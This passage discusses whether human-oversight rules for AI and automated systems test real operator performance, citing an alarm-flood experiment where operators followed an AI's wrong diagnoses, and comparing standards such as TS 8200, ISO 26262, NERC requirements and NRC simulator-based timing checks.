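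Operators can pass a checklist for overseeing an AI and still follow its mistakes. The students in Ung's alarm-flood experiment would have passed one, because they knew that the AI could be wrong and were free to overrule it, yet most of them followed its wrong diagnoses. Tests of a transfer of control under TS 8200 leave a similar gap if the engineer knows that the fault is coming, because they don't show how an engineer would handle an unexpected one.

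Other rules do require results, including ISO 26262 for drivers and California's rules for how robotaxi companies respond to emergency calls. NERC requires companies to verify, at least once, that their operators can perform each task the companies have identified as essential to real-time reliability.

The NRC's review guidance comes closest to what the critics want, although it concerns digital protection systems that don't learn. If a nuclear plant relies on operators to act by hand when such a system fails, the applicant has to compare the time available with the time the operators need, then confirm the estimate with real crews in a simulator. If the crews are too slow, the plant needs an automatic backup.
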